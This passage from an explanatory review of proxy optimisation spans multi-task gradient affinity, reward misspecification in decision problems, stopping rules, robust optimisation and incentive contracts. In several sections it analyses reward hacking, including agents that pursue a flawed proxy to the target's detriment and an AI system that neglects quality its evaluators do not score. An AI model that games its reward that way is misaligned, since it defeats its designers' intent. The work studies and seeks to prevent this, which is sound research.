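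The most favourable result comes from chemistry. In *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, Zhang and Cheng (2026) trained networks on all 66 pairs of 12 toxicity tests. They found a correlation of 0.71 between the cosine of the two tasks' gradients and the gain from joint training. Joint training helped 78% of the pairs with a cosine above 0.05 and 31% of those below 0.02.

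| Study | Tasks | Measure | Correlation with gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azorin and colleagues | 5 vision tasks | average cosine | −0.08 |
| Azorin and colleagues | 5 vision tasks | average affinity | −0.02 |
| Ayman and colleagues | 9 facial attributes | average affinity | 0.16 |
| Ayman and colleagues | 7 temperature series | average affinity | 0.43 |
| Ayman and colleagues | 10 molecule classifications | average affinity | 0.33 |
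| Ayman and colleagues | 10 transit-demand tasks | average affinity | 0.10 |
| Zhang and Cheng | 12 toxicity tests | cosine late in training | 0.71 |

A prediction based on gradients can be wrong because the estimate is noisy or confounded, because training loss differs from test performance, or because agreement changes along the path. Only the last cause applies to the quadratic examples, where every gradient is exact and there is no test set. The other two would make predictions unreliable even if agreement never changed.

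### Noisy and confounded estimates

Ayman and colleagues found that affinity varied a lot from step to step, but its average over training was very stable from run to run. On CelebA, the correlation between affinity and gain was low in every run, so noise is unlikely to be the main reason it was low.

Confounding can remain however many gradients are averaged. Suppose chemists have tested one set of molecules for toxicity and a different set for solubility. The two tasks' gradients may then differ because the molecules differ, even if the properties are closely related. Zhang and Cheng tested this by reducing the share of molecules that had labels for both tasks. They compared the cosines between the tasks' gradients with the correlations between the tasks' labels. These correlations measure how related two tasks are, not the gains from training them together. On a dataset of drug side effects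 in which every drug had a label for every task, the match between the cosines and the correlations was 0.94.

In the overlap experiment, which covered 66 task pairs, the match started lower, at 0.79 with full overlap, and fell to 0.53 at 40%, 0.25 at 30% and 0.15 at 10%. Zhang and Cheng conclude that gradient comparisons are unreliable below about 30% overlap. But they judged those comparisons against label correlations computed from the same shared molecules, which also became less reliable as overlap fell. They attribute about half of the decline to this. They tested only chemistry datasets. Sharing samples is also not enough to make gradient agreement predict gain, because the vision tasks of Azorin and colleagues had labels on the same images and the correlation with gain was still close to zero.

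The cosine between two tasks' gradients also leaves out how much data each task has. In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025), the tasks' gradients were almost at right angles on average. Yet when the researchers increased the number of resistivity samples from 5,000 to 52,388, the share of the variation in hardness that the network explained fell from 0.87 to 0.67.

### Training loss and test performance

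Gradients describe how training loss changes, but a gain is an improvement on new data. Measuring affinity on held-out data doesn't solve this problem, since Fifty and colleagues found that the resulting affinities correlated at 0.98 with those from the training data. This is probably because a step on task i doesn't use task j's labels and so can't memorise them. The network memorises j's labels through steps on j, which the affinity of i on j doesn't measure.

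Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, compared networks at equal training loss. They split a set of clothing images into two halves, treated the halves as separate tasks, and made a third task by shuffling the labels of the second half. Adding the second half to training on the first improved test accuracy on the first, and adding the shuffled version reduced it. Both differences appeared while the training loss was still more than a thousand times its final value, so neither came from how far training had reduced the loss.

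They then varied the amount of conflict. They divided CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into 20 tasks of five classes each, chose three as targets, and trained each target with random sets of the other tasks. More conflict between the target's gradient and the combined gradient was correlated with a sharper minimum and noisier gradients, but had almost no correlation with test accuracy. On the fish classification task, the set of partner tasks with the most conflict gave the best accuracy.

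Conflict may even help by preventing overfitting. *Resolving Token-Space Gradient Conflicts* (2025) cites Jiang and colleagues' argument for this, and reports that transformers overfitted when researchers removed conflict by giving tasks separate weights.

### Change along the path

Fifty and colleagues found that in the first steps of training, all the tasks had similar, positive affinities for each other. Differences emerged later, and in some cases the ranking of partners reversed. Groups based on affinities from the whole run were 5.13% more accurate than random groups. Using only the first, middle or final quarter of training reduced this advantage to 3.67%, 4.31% or 4.02%, respectively.

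Jeong and Yoon (2025), in *Selective Task Group Updates for Multi-Task Optimization*, argue that even the full average can miss changes in the relations between tasks, and that affinity leaves out each task's own weights. They regroup the tasks during training and update the groups one after another. With 11 Taskonomy tasks, the number of groups tended to rise as training went on, which they interpret as growing competition. Average performance was 1.42% below single-task networks, compared with 8.65% when they updated all the tasks together. However, updating every task separately, without grouping, reduced the shortfall to 2.48%, so most of the improvement did not depend on affinity.

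Gradients from a single point can predict the outcome of training if the outcome is close to that point. Li, Sharma and Zhang (2024), in *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity*, first train a network on all the tasks, then compute how its output for each example changes with each weight. They treat these rates as constant, which lets them estimate the best weights for any group of tasks by logistic regression instead of further training. On 100 tasks from a YouTube social network, the estimated scores for pairs came within 5.7% of those from full training and took 45 times less computation. (The 5.7% is a ratio of squares, so a typical error was about 24% of a typical score.)

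The method depends on the weights staying close to where they started. In tests on two datasets, Li and colleagues fine-tuned networks on random groups of tasks, and 94% of the networks moved a distance of less than 10% of the size of their starting weights. For one type of network, the approximation's squared relative error rose from 0.04% at a distance of 1% to 3.4% at 10%.

Li and colleagues estimate how well a jointly trained network performs, which is easier than estimating a gain. A gain is the difference between two performances and is often small, so an estimate can be close to the final performance and still give the wrong sign for the gain. When Ayman and colleagues compared the method's pairwise scores with gains on their four datasets, the correlations ranged from −0.27 to 0.28.

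## Small decision problems with linear rewards: agreement everywhere, failure at the boundary

In the examples so far, gradients that agreed at one point could conflict at another. This can't happen in a small decision problem with a fixed list of states and actions, because the gradients of the proxy and the target with respect to the visit counts are each constant across policies. Karwowski and colleagues show that optimising a proxy whose gradient agrees with the target's can still lower the target, because the optimiser eventually reaches the limits of the visit counts that any policy can produce and has to change direction.

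### The region of achievable visit counts

A policy's visit counts are the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. No count can be negative, and the visits to each state must equal the arrivals there, including the chance of starting in it. These conditions are linear, so the achievable visit counts form a convex polytope, which is like a polygon without dents but can have any number of dimensions. Each corner comes from a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in a given state. With S states and A actions, the polytope has at most S(A − 1) dimensions and A to the power S corners. Two states and two actions give a flat region with up to four corners. Ten states and four actions give up to 30 dimensions and up to about a million corners.

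The expected reward is linear in the visit counts, and its gradient is the list of rewards. But part of that list may have no effect on which policy is better. Adding 10 to every reward, for example, raises the expected reward of every policy equally. Karwowski and colleagues remove this part by projecting the rewards onto the directions in which visit counts can change.

Projection can change the sign of the cosine between two rewards. Suppose there is one state with two actions, and the target rewards them with 1 and 0, while the proxy rewards them with 10 and 11. The cosine between the two lists is 0.67, although the proxy favours the wrong action. Since the counts of the two actions have a fixed sum, only the difference between their rewards affects how policies are ranked. The projection therefore subtracts the mean from each list, which leaves (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), with a cosine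 of −1. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the angle between two projected rewards is zero exactly when both rank all policies in the same order.

Because the objectives are linear, the curvature term in the earlier bound on the step size is zero. If the gradients agree, a step of any length along the proxy's gradient raises the target, provided it stays inside the polytope, so any failure must come from the boundary.

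### A path that turns

A two-dimensional example shows how. The region has corners at (−4, 3), (2, 0), (2, −1) and (−4, −1), where x and y measure changes in visit counts from a starting policy at (0, 0). The proxy is y and the target is x + y. Their gradients are (0, 1) and (1, 1), which are 45° apart at every point (cosine 0.71).

Steepest ascent on the proxy goes straight up from (0, 0) until it meets the top edge at (0, 1). From there it can still increase y by moving left along the edge, which rises one unit for every two units to the left. Along the edge, each one-unit increase in the proxy lowers the target by one unit. The path ends at the corner (−4, 3), the proxy optimum.

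| Point | Proxy, y | Target, x + y |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the start | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1), where the path meets the edge | 1 | 1 |
| (−4, 3), the proxy optimum | 3 | −1 |
| (2, 0), the target's optimum | 0 | 2 |

The target ends below its starting value, its best value on the path and its best attainable value. Yet the cosine between the gradients is still 0.71 at (−4, 3), so a rule like Du and colleagues', which rechecks the cosine at every step, would never have been triggered. As with optimisers such as Adam, the better test uses the direction the optimiser moves. Measured that way, the target gains 1 per unit of distance on the way up and loses 0.45 per unit along the edge.

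The angle between proxy and target alone doesn't determine the outcome either. The reward y − x is also at 45° to the proxy, but if it were the target, the same path would raise it from 0 to 1 and then to 7, its highest value in the region. Karwowski and colleagues give a necessary condition for the target to start falling at a boundary. The angle between proxy and target must be larger than the angle between the proxy and the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The top edge's normal, (1, 2), is 26.6° from the proxy, so a target at 45° can fall there. The reward x + y does fall, because its gradient lies on the far side of the normal from the proxy, while y − x keeps rising because its gradient lies on the other side of the proxy.

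In higher dimensions the path may meet many boundaries and turn at each one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases from one leg of steepest ascent to the next. If a later leg were steeper than the current one, a straight line from the current point to a point on that leg would also be steeper. Because the region is convex, that line would lie inside it, and steepest ascent would already have followed it. The path therefore turns further from the proxy's gradient with each leg, which is why the target is more likely to fall late in optimisation than early.

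### When a small angle is not enough

The proxy optimum can jump when the proxy changes only slightly. With x + y still as the target, the proxies x + 1.9y and x + 2.1y are 17° and 20° from it. The optimum of x + 1.9y is (2, 0), where the target has its maximum, 2. The optimum of x + 2.1y is (−4, 3), where the target is −1. Between them, the proxy x + 2y is equally high all along the top edge, which joins these two corners. In general, the optimal policies for a linear reward form a face of the polytope, as *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (2026) explains for problems in which the losses vary from one episode to the next. Karwowski and colleagues found the same jump in a problem with two states and two actions, where the optimal policy switched corners once the angle between the rewards passed a critical value.

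That critical value can be tiny. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an agent that moves between a common state worth 0, a waypoint worth −1 and a goal worth a large amount, say 20. In the common state it can try to leave, and each attempt succeeds with a small probability, say 1/30. At the waypoint it can stay or move on to the goal, and from the goal it returns to the common state. They judge policies by long-run average reward per step, so the share of time spent in each state replaces the visit counts. The achievable shares also form a polytope, here a triangle.

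The best policy always moves on. A full cycle takes 32 steps on average, 30 of them in the common state, and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or 0.59 per step. Suppose the proxy gives the waypoint a reward of 1 instead of −1 and is otherwise correct. The projected angle between proxy and target is only 5°. But on the proxy, the full cycle earns 0.66 per step and staying at the waypoint earns 1, so the proxy's optimal policy is to stay there forever. That policy earns a target reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible, while choosing actions at random would average 0.29.

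The angle is small because the goal's reward of 20 dominates both lists of rewards. But the agent can spend at most one step in 32 at the goal, which makes the triangle so flat that the normal to its long upper edge is less than 1° from the proxy. A tilt of 5° is therefore enough to cross that normal.

The error in this proxy is also plausible. People who compare short stretches of behaviour may prefer one because it ends in a promising state. Marklund and colleagues prove that a standard method of learning rewards from such comparisons can then treat that state as valuable in itself. In their example, any such confusion, however slight, leads to the worst outcome if the reward at the goal is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough.

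### How often the target falls

Karwowski and colleagues measured how common such falls are in four kinds of artificial problem. In the first, an agent walks on a square grid with sides of 2 to 14 cells, and in the second, the grid has a cliff that the agent may slip over. The other two were branching trees and random transition tables with 2 to 512 states. For each problem they drew two random rewards, R₀ and R₁, and set between 10% and 90% of the values to zero. R₀ was the target, and the proxies were ten mixtures of the form (1 − t)R₀ + tR₁, with t between 0 and 1. Two random rewards with many values are usually almost at right angles, so the mixtures made a wide range of angles with R₀.

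Karwowski and colleagues used two methods, each with a number α that sets the optimisation pressure. The first maximised the proxy plus α times the entropy of the policy's choices, a measure of their randomness. The second chose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the expected proxy reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. When α is large the policy is nearly random, and as α approaches zero it approaches the proxy optimum. They defined the pressure as e to the power −α and tested 27 levels, from 0.01 to 0.99.

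They collected 30,400 data points, each for one proxy in one problem under one training method. In 19.3% of them, the target ended below the highest value it had reached at lower pressure. In the other 80.7%, the target was highest at the highest pressure, so stopping at a lower level would not have helped. The proxy could still have led to a poor policy in these cases, because the target can rise all the way and still end well short of its best attainable value, as it did in the quadratic run that started at θ = −20.

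The 19.3% depends on how Karwowski and colleagues drew the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for proxies in general. Mixtures with a small t are nearly copies of the target and seldom fail. People who design rewards don't draw them at random, and their mistakes may cause failure more or less often than random ones.

In a separate test on random transition tables, the correlation between the angle and the size of the drop was 0.29, so the angle accounted for about 8% of the variation. The target also tended to peak at lower pressure when the proxy was farther from it, with a correlation of −0.34. The number of states made no detectable difference. The geometry predicts a weak link with the angle, because the size of a drop also depends on the shape of the polytope and on which side of the normal the target lies.

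There is less evidence that boundaries cause these drops than that the drops occur. Neither training method follows steepest ascent exactly. An entropy bonus, for example, keeps the probability of every action above zero, so the path bends before it reaches the boundary. Karwowski and colleagues ran exact steepest ascent on a problem with three states and two actions, and the changes of direction came where the path met the boundary. Larger problems have too many corners for the exact calculation to be feasible.

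A commenter on the blog post by Karwowski and colleagues doubted that reinforcement learning on language models resembles ascent through visit counts. Such training adjusts a network's weights, and visit counts are not a linear function of those weights. So the angle between two rewards' gradients with respect to the weights can change at every step, even though the angle between the rewards is constant in the space of visit counts.

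### Stopping while every plausible target still rises

Karwowski and colleagues decide when to stop without knowing the target, using only an upper bound θ on its angle to the proxy. Let α now be the angle between the proxy's gradient and the direction in which the optimiser is moving. The angle between that direction and the target's gradient is then at most α + θ. Every possible target rises while this sum is below 90°, but at least one falls once the sum passes 90°.

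The optimiser can calculate cos α without knowing the target. It is the proxy's gain per unit of distance divided by the length of the projected proxy reward. The condition α + θ > 90° is the same as cos α < sin θ, so the rule is to stop before the first leg on which

(gain in proxy) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the projected proxy reward).

This is the inequality in the corollary that Karwowski and colleagues prove. Their pseudocode reverses it, apparently by mistake, so anyone who followed the pseudocode literally would often stop before the first step.

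In the plane example, the proxy's gradient has length 1 and θ is 45°, so the threshold is 0.71. The proxy gains 1 per unit of distance on the way up, so the run continues. Along the edge it would gain only 0.45, so the run stops at (0, 1), where the target is highest on the path. The run stops there whichever target is the true one. If the true target is y − x, stopping at (0, 1) gives 1 instead of the 7 available at the end of the path.

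In the waypoint example, steepest ascent from the policy that acts at random raises the target from 0.29 to 0.59 as the path reaches the full cycle, then lowers it to −1 as the path follows the long edge to the waypoint. Along that edge, the proxy gains only 0.016 times the length of the projected reward per unit of distance. This is below the threshold for a 5° bound, which is 0.087 times that length, so the rule stops at the full cycle, the best policy. The useful part of the path is about 0.02 units long and the harmful part about 1.35, so stopping slightly late would have lowered the target only a little, but continuing to the end would have lowered it by more than it had gained.

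Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on the same problems as before, where they knew the angle because they had constructed both rewards. The rule prevented every drop in the target's value, but it also gave up between 10% and 44% of that value on average, compared with optimising the proxy fully. The table shows the losses for training with an entropy bonus, and the losses for the other method were similar.

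| Problem | Mean loss of true reward | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random transition tables | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20% | 10% |
| Grids with rewards at the ends | 29% | 21% |
| Grids with a cost-free path | 41% | 36% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 44% |

The losses are large because the rule is designed for the worst target within the bound, and the true target is rarely that one. In about four-fifths of the runs there was no drop to prevent, so stopping early could only reduce reward. Even in the runs where the target did fall, a line fitted by Karwowski and colleagues suggests that stopping early helped only when the drop exceeded about a fifth of the target's range. The rule is therefore most useful when a fall would be much worse than a missed gain. The losses were smaller when the angle was small.

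One reader objected that the rule would stop too early to be useful. In a video game where the proxy rewards moving right, the first improvements over random play also make the character more likely to fall into a pit. A target that rewards falling into pits would therefore increase at first and decrease once the character learned to jump, so the rule would have to stop before the first obstacle. Another commenter replied that the bound on the angle excludes targets so opposed to the proxy. This answers the objection when the bound is tight, but if the bound is close to 90°, the rule has to allow for almost any target that agrees with the proxy at first, so the objection stands.

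*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a related conclusion by limiting an agent's capabilities instead of its training. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect proxy does worse than a policy that ignores the proxy, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the target. A proxy that carries little of this information can still help if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

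### Where the bound comes from

The guarantee holds only if the true angle is no larger than the assumed bound. With an assumed bound of 20° in the plane example, the threshold would have been 0.34. The gain of 0.45 along the edge would have exceeded it, and the run would have ended at (−4, 3), where the target is −1. A bound that is too large is safe but makes the run stop sooner than necessary.

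Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from direct evaluations of the target when these are possible but expensive. They also outline a procedure that needs few such evaluations. It optimises the proxy until the stopping rule applies, obtains a more accurate proxy with a smaller bound on the angle, and continues from the same policy. In the plane example, replacing the proxy y with x + 1.2y at (0, 1) would bring it within 6° of the target, and the run would then move along the edge to the target's optimum at (2, 0). They prove that the procedure reaches the target's optimum if the bounds shrink to zero, but they did not test it at scale.

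*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites this geometry to explain why proxy and target diverge, but it limits the KL divergence from the reference policy instead of the angle. In their model, the limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Developers know that number, but they don't know the target, which they would need to calculate the angle.

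John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, replied to the blog post with a more basic objection, that Goodhart's law is "about generalization, not approximation". If a proxy is always within ε of the target, optimising it comes within 2ε of the target's best value. Serious failures therefore require a proxy that is badly wrong somewhere, as a bounty on dead snakes is once people start farming snakes. A bound on the angle assumes that the proxy is roughly right overall, which is false in such cases.

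A co-author of the paper agreed that the angle does not always match what people mean by a close proxy. The angle gives every state and action the same weight, however rarely a policy visits it, so two rewards can look almost identical on the behaviour people have seen and still be far apart by this measure. The waypoint example shows the opposite problem. The angle is small because the two rewards agree about a goal the agent can hardly ever reach, but they disagree about a state where it can spend all its time.

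Weighting states and actions by how often a reference policy visits them gives the correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues use. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from that correlation, r, and look for the policy with the best worst case over all targets that satisfy it. Measured in standard deviations of the target reward under the reference policy, a policy's improvement over the reference is at least

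rp − √(1 − r²) × √(D − p²).

Here p is the policy's gain on the proxy, also in standard deviations, and D is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the policy's visits have moved from those of the reference policy. This expression has the same form as a worst-case objective that Karwowski and colleagues derive from the angle. The correlation r corresponds to cos θ, and √(1 − r²) to sin θ. The movement along the proxy's gradient is p, and the movement at right angles to it is √(D − p²). In the plane example, with a bound of 45°, the worst case is proportional to y − |x|. It is highest at (0, 1), so here searching the whole region finds nothing better than stopping early on the path.

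We can also apply the formula to the waypoint example, with random behaviour as the reference policy. The correlation between proxy and target is 0.99, so it gives as little warning as the angle does. But the term for sideways movement is much larger for staying at the waypoint, which raises the agent's time there from about 3% to 100%, than for the full cycle, which stays close to the reference policy's visits. The target reward that the formula guarantees is therefore at most −1 per step for staying at the waypoint and about 0.59 for the full cycle. An agent that maximised this worst case would not stay at the waypoint, whereas one that maximised the proxy would.

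If the reference policy never takes an action in some state, the correlation doesn't restrict the target there, and the worst case is unlimited. The method can't detect that the proxy is wrong about Wentworth's snake farms, but it heavily penalises a policy for taking actions on which nobody has compared the proxy with the target.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in five simulated environments, including traffic control and a language model trained on a learned reward. Its worst-case results were better than those of an earlier method by Laidlaw and colleagues that penalises distance from the reference policy. But like the stopping rule, it needs a number that describes the unknown target, in this case r, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged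 from 0.3 for traffic control to 0.9 for managing blood glucose.

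## Partial measures: paying for one task and spending a fixed budget

A proxy often differs from its target because it leaves something out. For example, a garage owner may find it easier to count the repairs a mechanic completes than to judge whether the customer needed them. The management scholar Steven Kerr collected such cases in "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" (1975), and economists have since worked out how much harm an incomplete measure can do. The harm depends on whether rewarding the measured task merely fails to encourage the unmeasured tasks or takes resources away from them.

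### Choosing a pay rate

*Multitask Principal—Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduced the standard model of a worker with several tasks. George Baker analysed imperfect performance measures in 1992 and 2002. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) gives a version without risk.

A worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, a = (a₁, …, aₙ). The effort is worth f·a to the employer, where f lists the value of a unit of effort on each task. No court could enforce a contract based on that value, so the employer bases pay on a measure, g·a. The wage is a fixed salary plus b times the measure, and the effort costs the worker ½‖a‖².

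An extra unit of effort on task i earns the worker bgᵢ and costs aᵢ. The worker therefore increases aᵢ until it equals bgᵢ, which gives a = bg. The target is the net value, meaning what the effort is worth minus what it costs:

N(b) = b f·g − ½b²‖g‖².

The wage doesn't appear because it only moves money from one party to the other. The slope of N is f·g − b‖g‖², so the best pay rate is

b* = f·g / ‖g‖² = (‖f‖/‖g‖) cos θ,

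where θ is the angle between f and g. At that rate the net value is ½‖f‖²cos²θ. If the employer could pay for the true contribution, the worker would choose a = f and the net value would be ½‖f‖², so an imperfect measure keeps a fraction cos²θ of the ideal. This is the earlier bound for a single gradient step, with the pay rate as the step size and L = 1, except that here the bound is exact.

Suppose two tasks are equally valuable and the employer can measure only one, so f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0). At incentive rate b, the net value N is b − ½b². It peaks at 0.5 when b = 1, compared with an ideal of 1, then falls to zero at b = 2 and −1.5 at b = 3. More generally, N is a downward-opening parabola in b that equals zero at b = 0. If f·g is positive, some incentive therefore helps, but doubling the best rate brings N back to zero.

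The employer's gross benefit never falls in this example. At b = 3 the effort is worth 3, three times as much as at b = 1, but it costs the worker 4.5, and the worker won't take the job unless the wage covers that cost. The overshoot would occur even if no task were omitted. With a perfect measure, g = (1, 1), a pay rate of 3 would produce effort worth 6 at a cost of 9. Omitting the task lowers the maximum net benefit from 1 to 0.5.

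A measure can also include too much. If only the first task has value but the measure counts both, then f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1), and half of the worker's effort is useless. The best rate is 0.5 and the net value is 0.25, again half of the ideal. The length of g has no effect on the best attainable value, because an employer whose measure used units a hundred times smaller would pay a hundredth as much per unit.

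### Correlation, and the cost of each task

A performance measure can correlate with a worker's true contribution and still be a bad basis for pay, a point Gibbons credits to Baker. A division's earnings and the firm's share price may move together because the business cycle affects both. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, so a bonus based on them gives managers no reason to think about the long run. In the extreme case, the contribution is a₁ plus a random shock and the measure is a₂ plus the same shock. The two correlate perfectly at any fixed level of effort, but paying on the measure is worthless because f and g are at right angles.

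The size of the angle depends on the units of effort, as it did for gradients, but here the worker's costs determine which units to use. Until 1992, Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profits from repairs customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into unnecessary repairs, and Californian officials prepared to close Sears's repair shops throughout the state.

In a simplified version, let a₁ be honest repair work and a₂ be talking customers into repairs they don't need. Each adds 1 to measured profit per unit of effort, but the first is worth 1 to the firm and the second −0.5, because it damages the firm's reputation. Then f·g = 0.5, so a small commission should help if the two activities are equally hard. If persuasion is only a third as hard per unit, the mechanic does three times as much of it, and the net value becomes −0.5b − 2b², which is negative at every positive commission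 rate b.

*Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations* (Thiele, 2007) covers the general case of unequal costs. The employer should divide each product fᵢgᵢ by the cost of task i, then add up the results. The guarantee that some incentive helps applies to this sum.

### What risk adds

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by two properties. Distortion is the angle between f and g, and risk comes from events outside the worker's control that affect the measure. A risk-averse worker wants compensation for uncertain pay. If the measure's random part has variance σ² and the worker's aversion to risk is r, that compensation is ½rb²σ². The best rate, as Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, write it, falls to

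b* = f·g / (‖g‖² + rσ²).

In the example with one measured task, setting rσ² = 1 lowers the best rate from 1 to 0.5 and the net value from 0.5 to 0.25. A rate of 1, which was best without risk, now gives a net value of 0.

An employer may therefore have to choose between a precise measure of part of the job and a noisy measure of all of it. A noiseless measure of one task yields 0.5. A noisy measure of both tasks yields 2/(2 + rσ²), which is higher when rσ² is below 2.

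A second measure can help even if it is also distorted. Suppose the employer also has a measure with g = (1, 2), which overstates the second task. Paying 0.5 on each measure gives the worker a combined incentive of (1, 1) and achieves the full net value of 1. Thiele shows that an employer with as many independent measures as tasks can always restore the ideal division of effort this way. If the measures are noisy, though, fully restoring that division is usually not worth the added risk.

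### When tasks compete

In Gibbons's version of the model, paying for the first task leaves effort on the second at zero, the same as with no bonus. He points out that his cost function rules out tasks that compete for the worker's attention. If they do compete, even a small bonus can do harm.

Suppose a teacher works 40 hours a week regardless of pay. On a fixed salary, the teacher divides those hours sensibly between test preparation and creative problem-solving. A bonus for test scores, however small, gives the teacher a reason to move hours into test preparation. Better scores are valuable, so the gradients of the measure and the target agree. But the teacher can't follow the measure's gradient, because each extra hour on one task leaves an hour less for the other, much as a boundary changes the path's direction under linear rewards. If the original division was the best one, any change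 to it lowers the target.

This is one reason a fixed salary can be better than performance pay. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply the same reasoning to machines. A designer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly but not for accommodating other drivers, so it may be best to reward speed less strongly than the designer could.

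Employers can also choose whom they hire. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, consider a company that wants both profit and social impact but can measure profit better than impact. They show that the company may do best to appoint a manager who cares more about impact than the investors do, because it can then tie pay strongly to profit without drawing too many resources away from impact.

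### A budget that the proxy uses up

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask how bad the result can be when an optimiser spends a shared budget on an incomplete proxy. They describe the world by L attributes that people care about. The target is continuous and increases with every attribute. Resource use also increases with every attribute, up to a fixed limit, and each attribute has a minimum value. The proxy increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. The optimiser moves continuously through the feasible states, raising the proxy to its maximum or, if it has no maximum, without limit.

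Let the target be ln a + ln b, the budget a + b ≤ 100, and the proxy a. The optimiser starts at (16, 16), using 32 of the 100 units. The target's gradient there points along (1, 1), so its cosine with the proxy's gradient is 0.71. The optimiser can increase a without changing b until a reaches 84, after which it can increase a further only by reducing b.

| a (the proxy) | b | Target, ln a + ln b |
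|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 5.5 |
| 84 | 16 | 7.2 |
| 95 | 5 | 6.2 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| 99.9999 | 0.0001 | −4.6 |

The first 68 units of improvement in the proxy raise the target by 1.7, but the last unit, from 99 to 100, lowers the target without limit. The two gradients agree at every point on the path because more a is always good in itself. However, the cosine between them falls from 0.71 at the start to 0.19 at (84, 16) and 0.01 at (99, 1).

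Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles at a state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its floor there. If one were above its floor, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This isn't necessarily a disaster, because the floor may be acceptable.

Their main theorem gives the condition under which fully optimising an incomplete proxy is a disaster. Full optimisation takes the target to a chosen level u or below if the floor of an attribute the proxy omits is low enough. This holds for every u, every incomplete proxy and every omitted attribute if and only if, for each u, the feasible states with a target of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must make the world either impossible or bad.

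Compactness leads to disaster because a continuous proxy has a maximum on a compact set, so some state has the highest proxy value among the feasible states with a target of at least u. Lowering the omitted attribute in that state frees resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. If the floor allows this, the new state is feasible and has a higher proxy value than any state in the set. An optimiser that pushes the proxy to its limit must therefore end up outside the set, where the target is below u.

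The logarithmic example fits the theorem if we treat ln a and ln b as the attributes, since neither has a lower bound. In any feasible state with a target of at least u, a and b are each at most 100, so each must be at least eᵘ/100, and the set of these states is compact.

### What makes the loss unlimited

The result depends on several of these assumptions. If a law kept b at 5 or more, the run would end at (95, 5) with a target of 6.2, still higher than at the start. The target would end lower than it began only if the floor were below about 2.6. Stopping early would also prevent the loss. So would separate budgets of 50 for a and 50 for b, because reducing b would then leave no more to spend on a.

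The target's shape matters just as much. The three targets below have the same proxy, budget and starting point, and their gradients at the start all point along (1, 1).

| Target | At (16, 16) | At (84, 16) | As b approaches 0 | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln a + ln b | 5.5 | 7.2 | falls without limit | 7.8 |
| √a + √b | 8 | 13.2 | 10 | 14.1 |
| a + b | 32 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If the target is a + b, trading one attribute for the other doesn't change it. The compactness condition fails even if b can go far below zero, because states such as (1,100, −1,000) still have a target value of 100. If the target is √a + √b, it falls once the budget runs out, but only to 10, because b can't go below zero and the square root is finite there.

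Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give three conditions that are together sufficient for compactness. First, the target and resource use are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute. Second, each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed positive amount of the resource. Third, as an attribute grows, its sensitivity never rises and tends to zero, where sensitivity is the amount the target rises per unit of resource used on that attribute.

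The paper's example is a system that recommends content. The target is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four may add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. If revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, the target is 16. Shifting resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement raises the target to 20, when all four are at 5, and then lowers it to 14.1 at the proxy's optimum.

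Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present this as a case that meets the theorem's conditions, but the loss is limited. The square of an attribute grows as the attribute falls further below zero, so making diversity or well-being negative would use up resources instead of freeing them.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) studies an AI system that divides a fixed amount of effort among several aspects of quality, only some of which its evaluators score. Wang and Huang assume that the system also gives some weight to the true objective, and prove that the unscored aspects still get too little effort. But quality can't fall below zero, so the loss is finite. For example, suppose the target is √a + √b, where a is the effort spent on a scored aspect and b the effort spent on an unscored one. If the system gives the unscored aspect half its normal weight, it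 divides 100 units of effort 80 to 20 and reaches 13.4, not far below the best possible 14.1.

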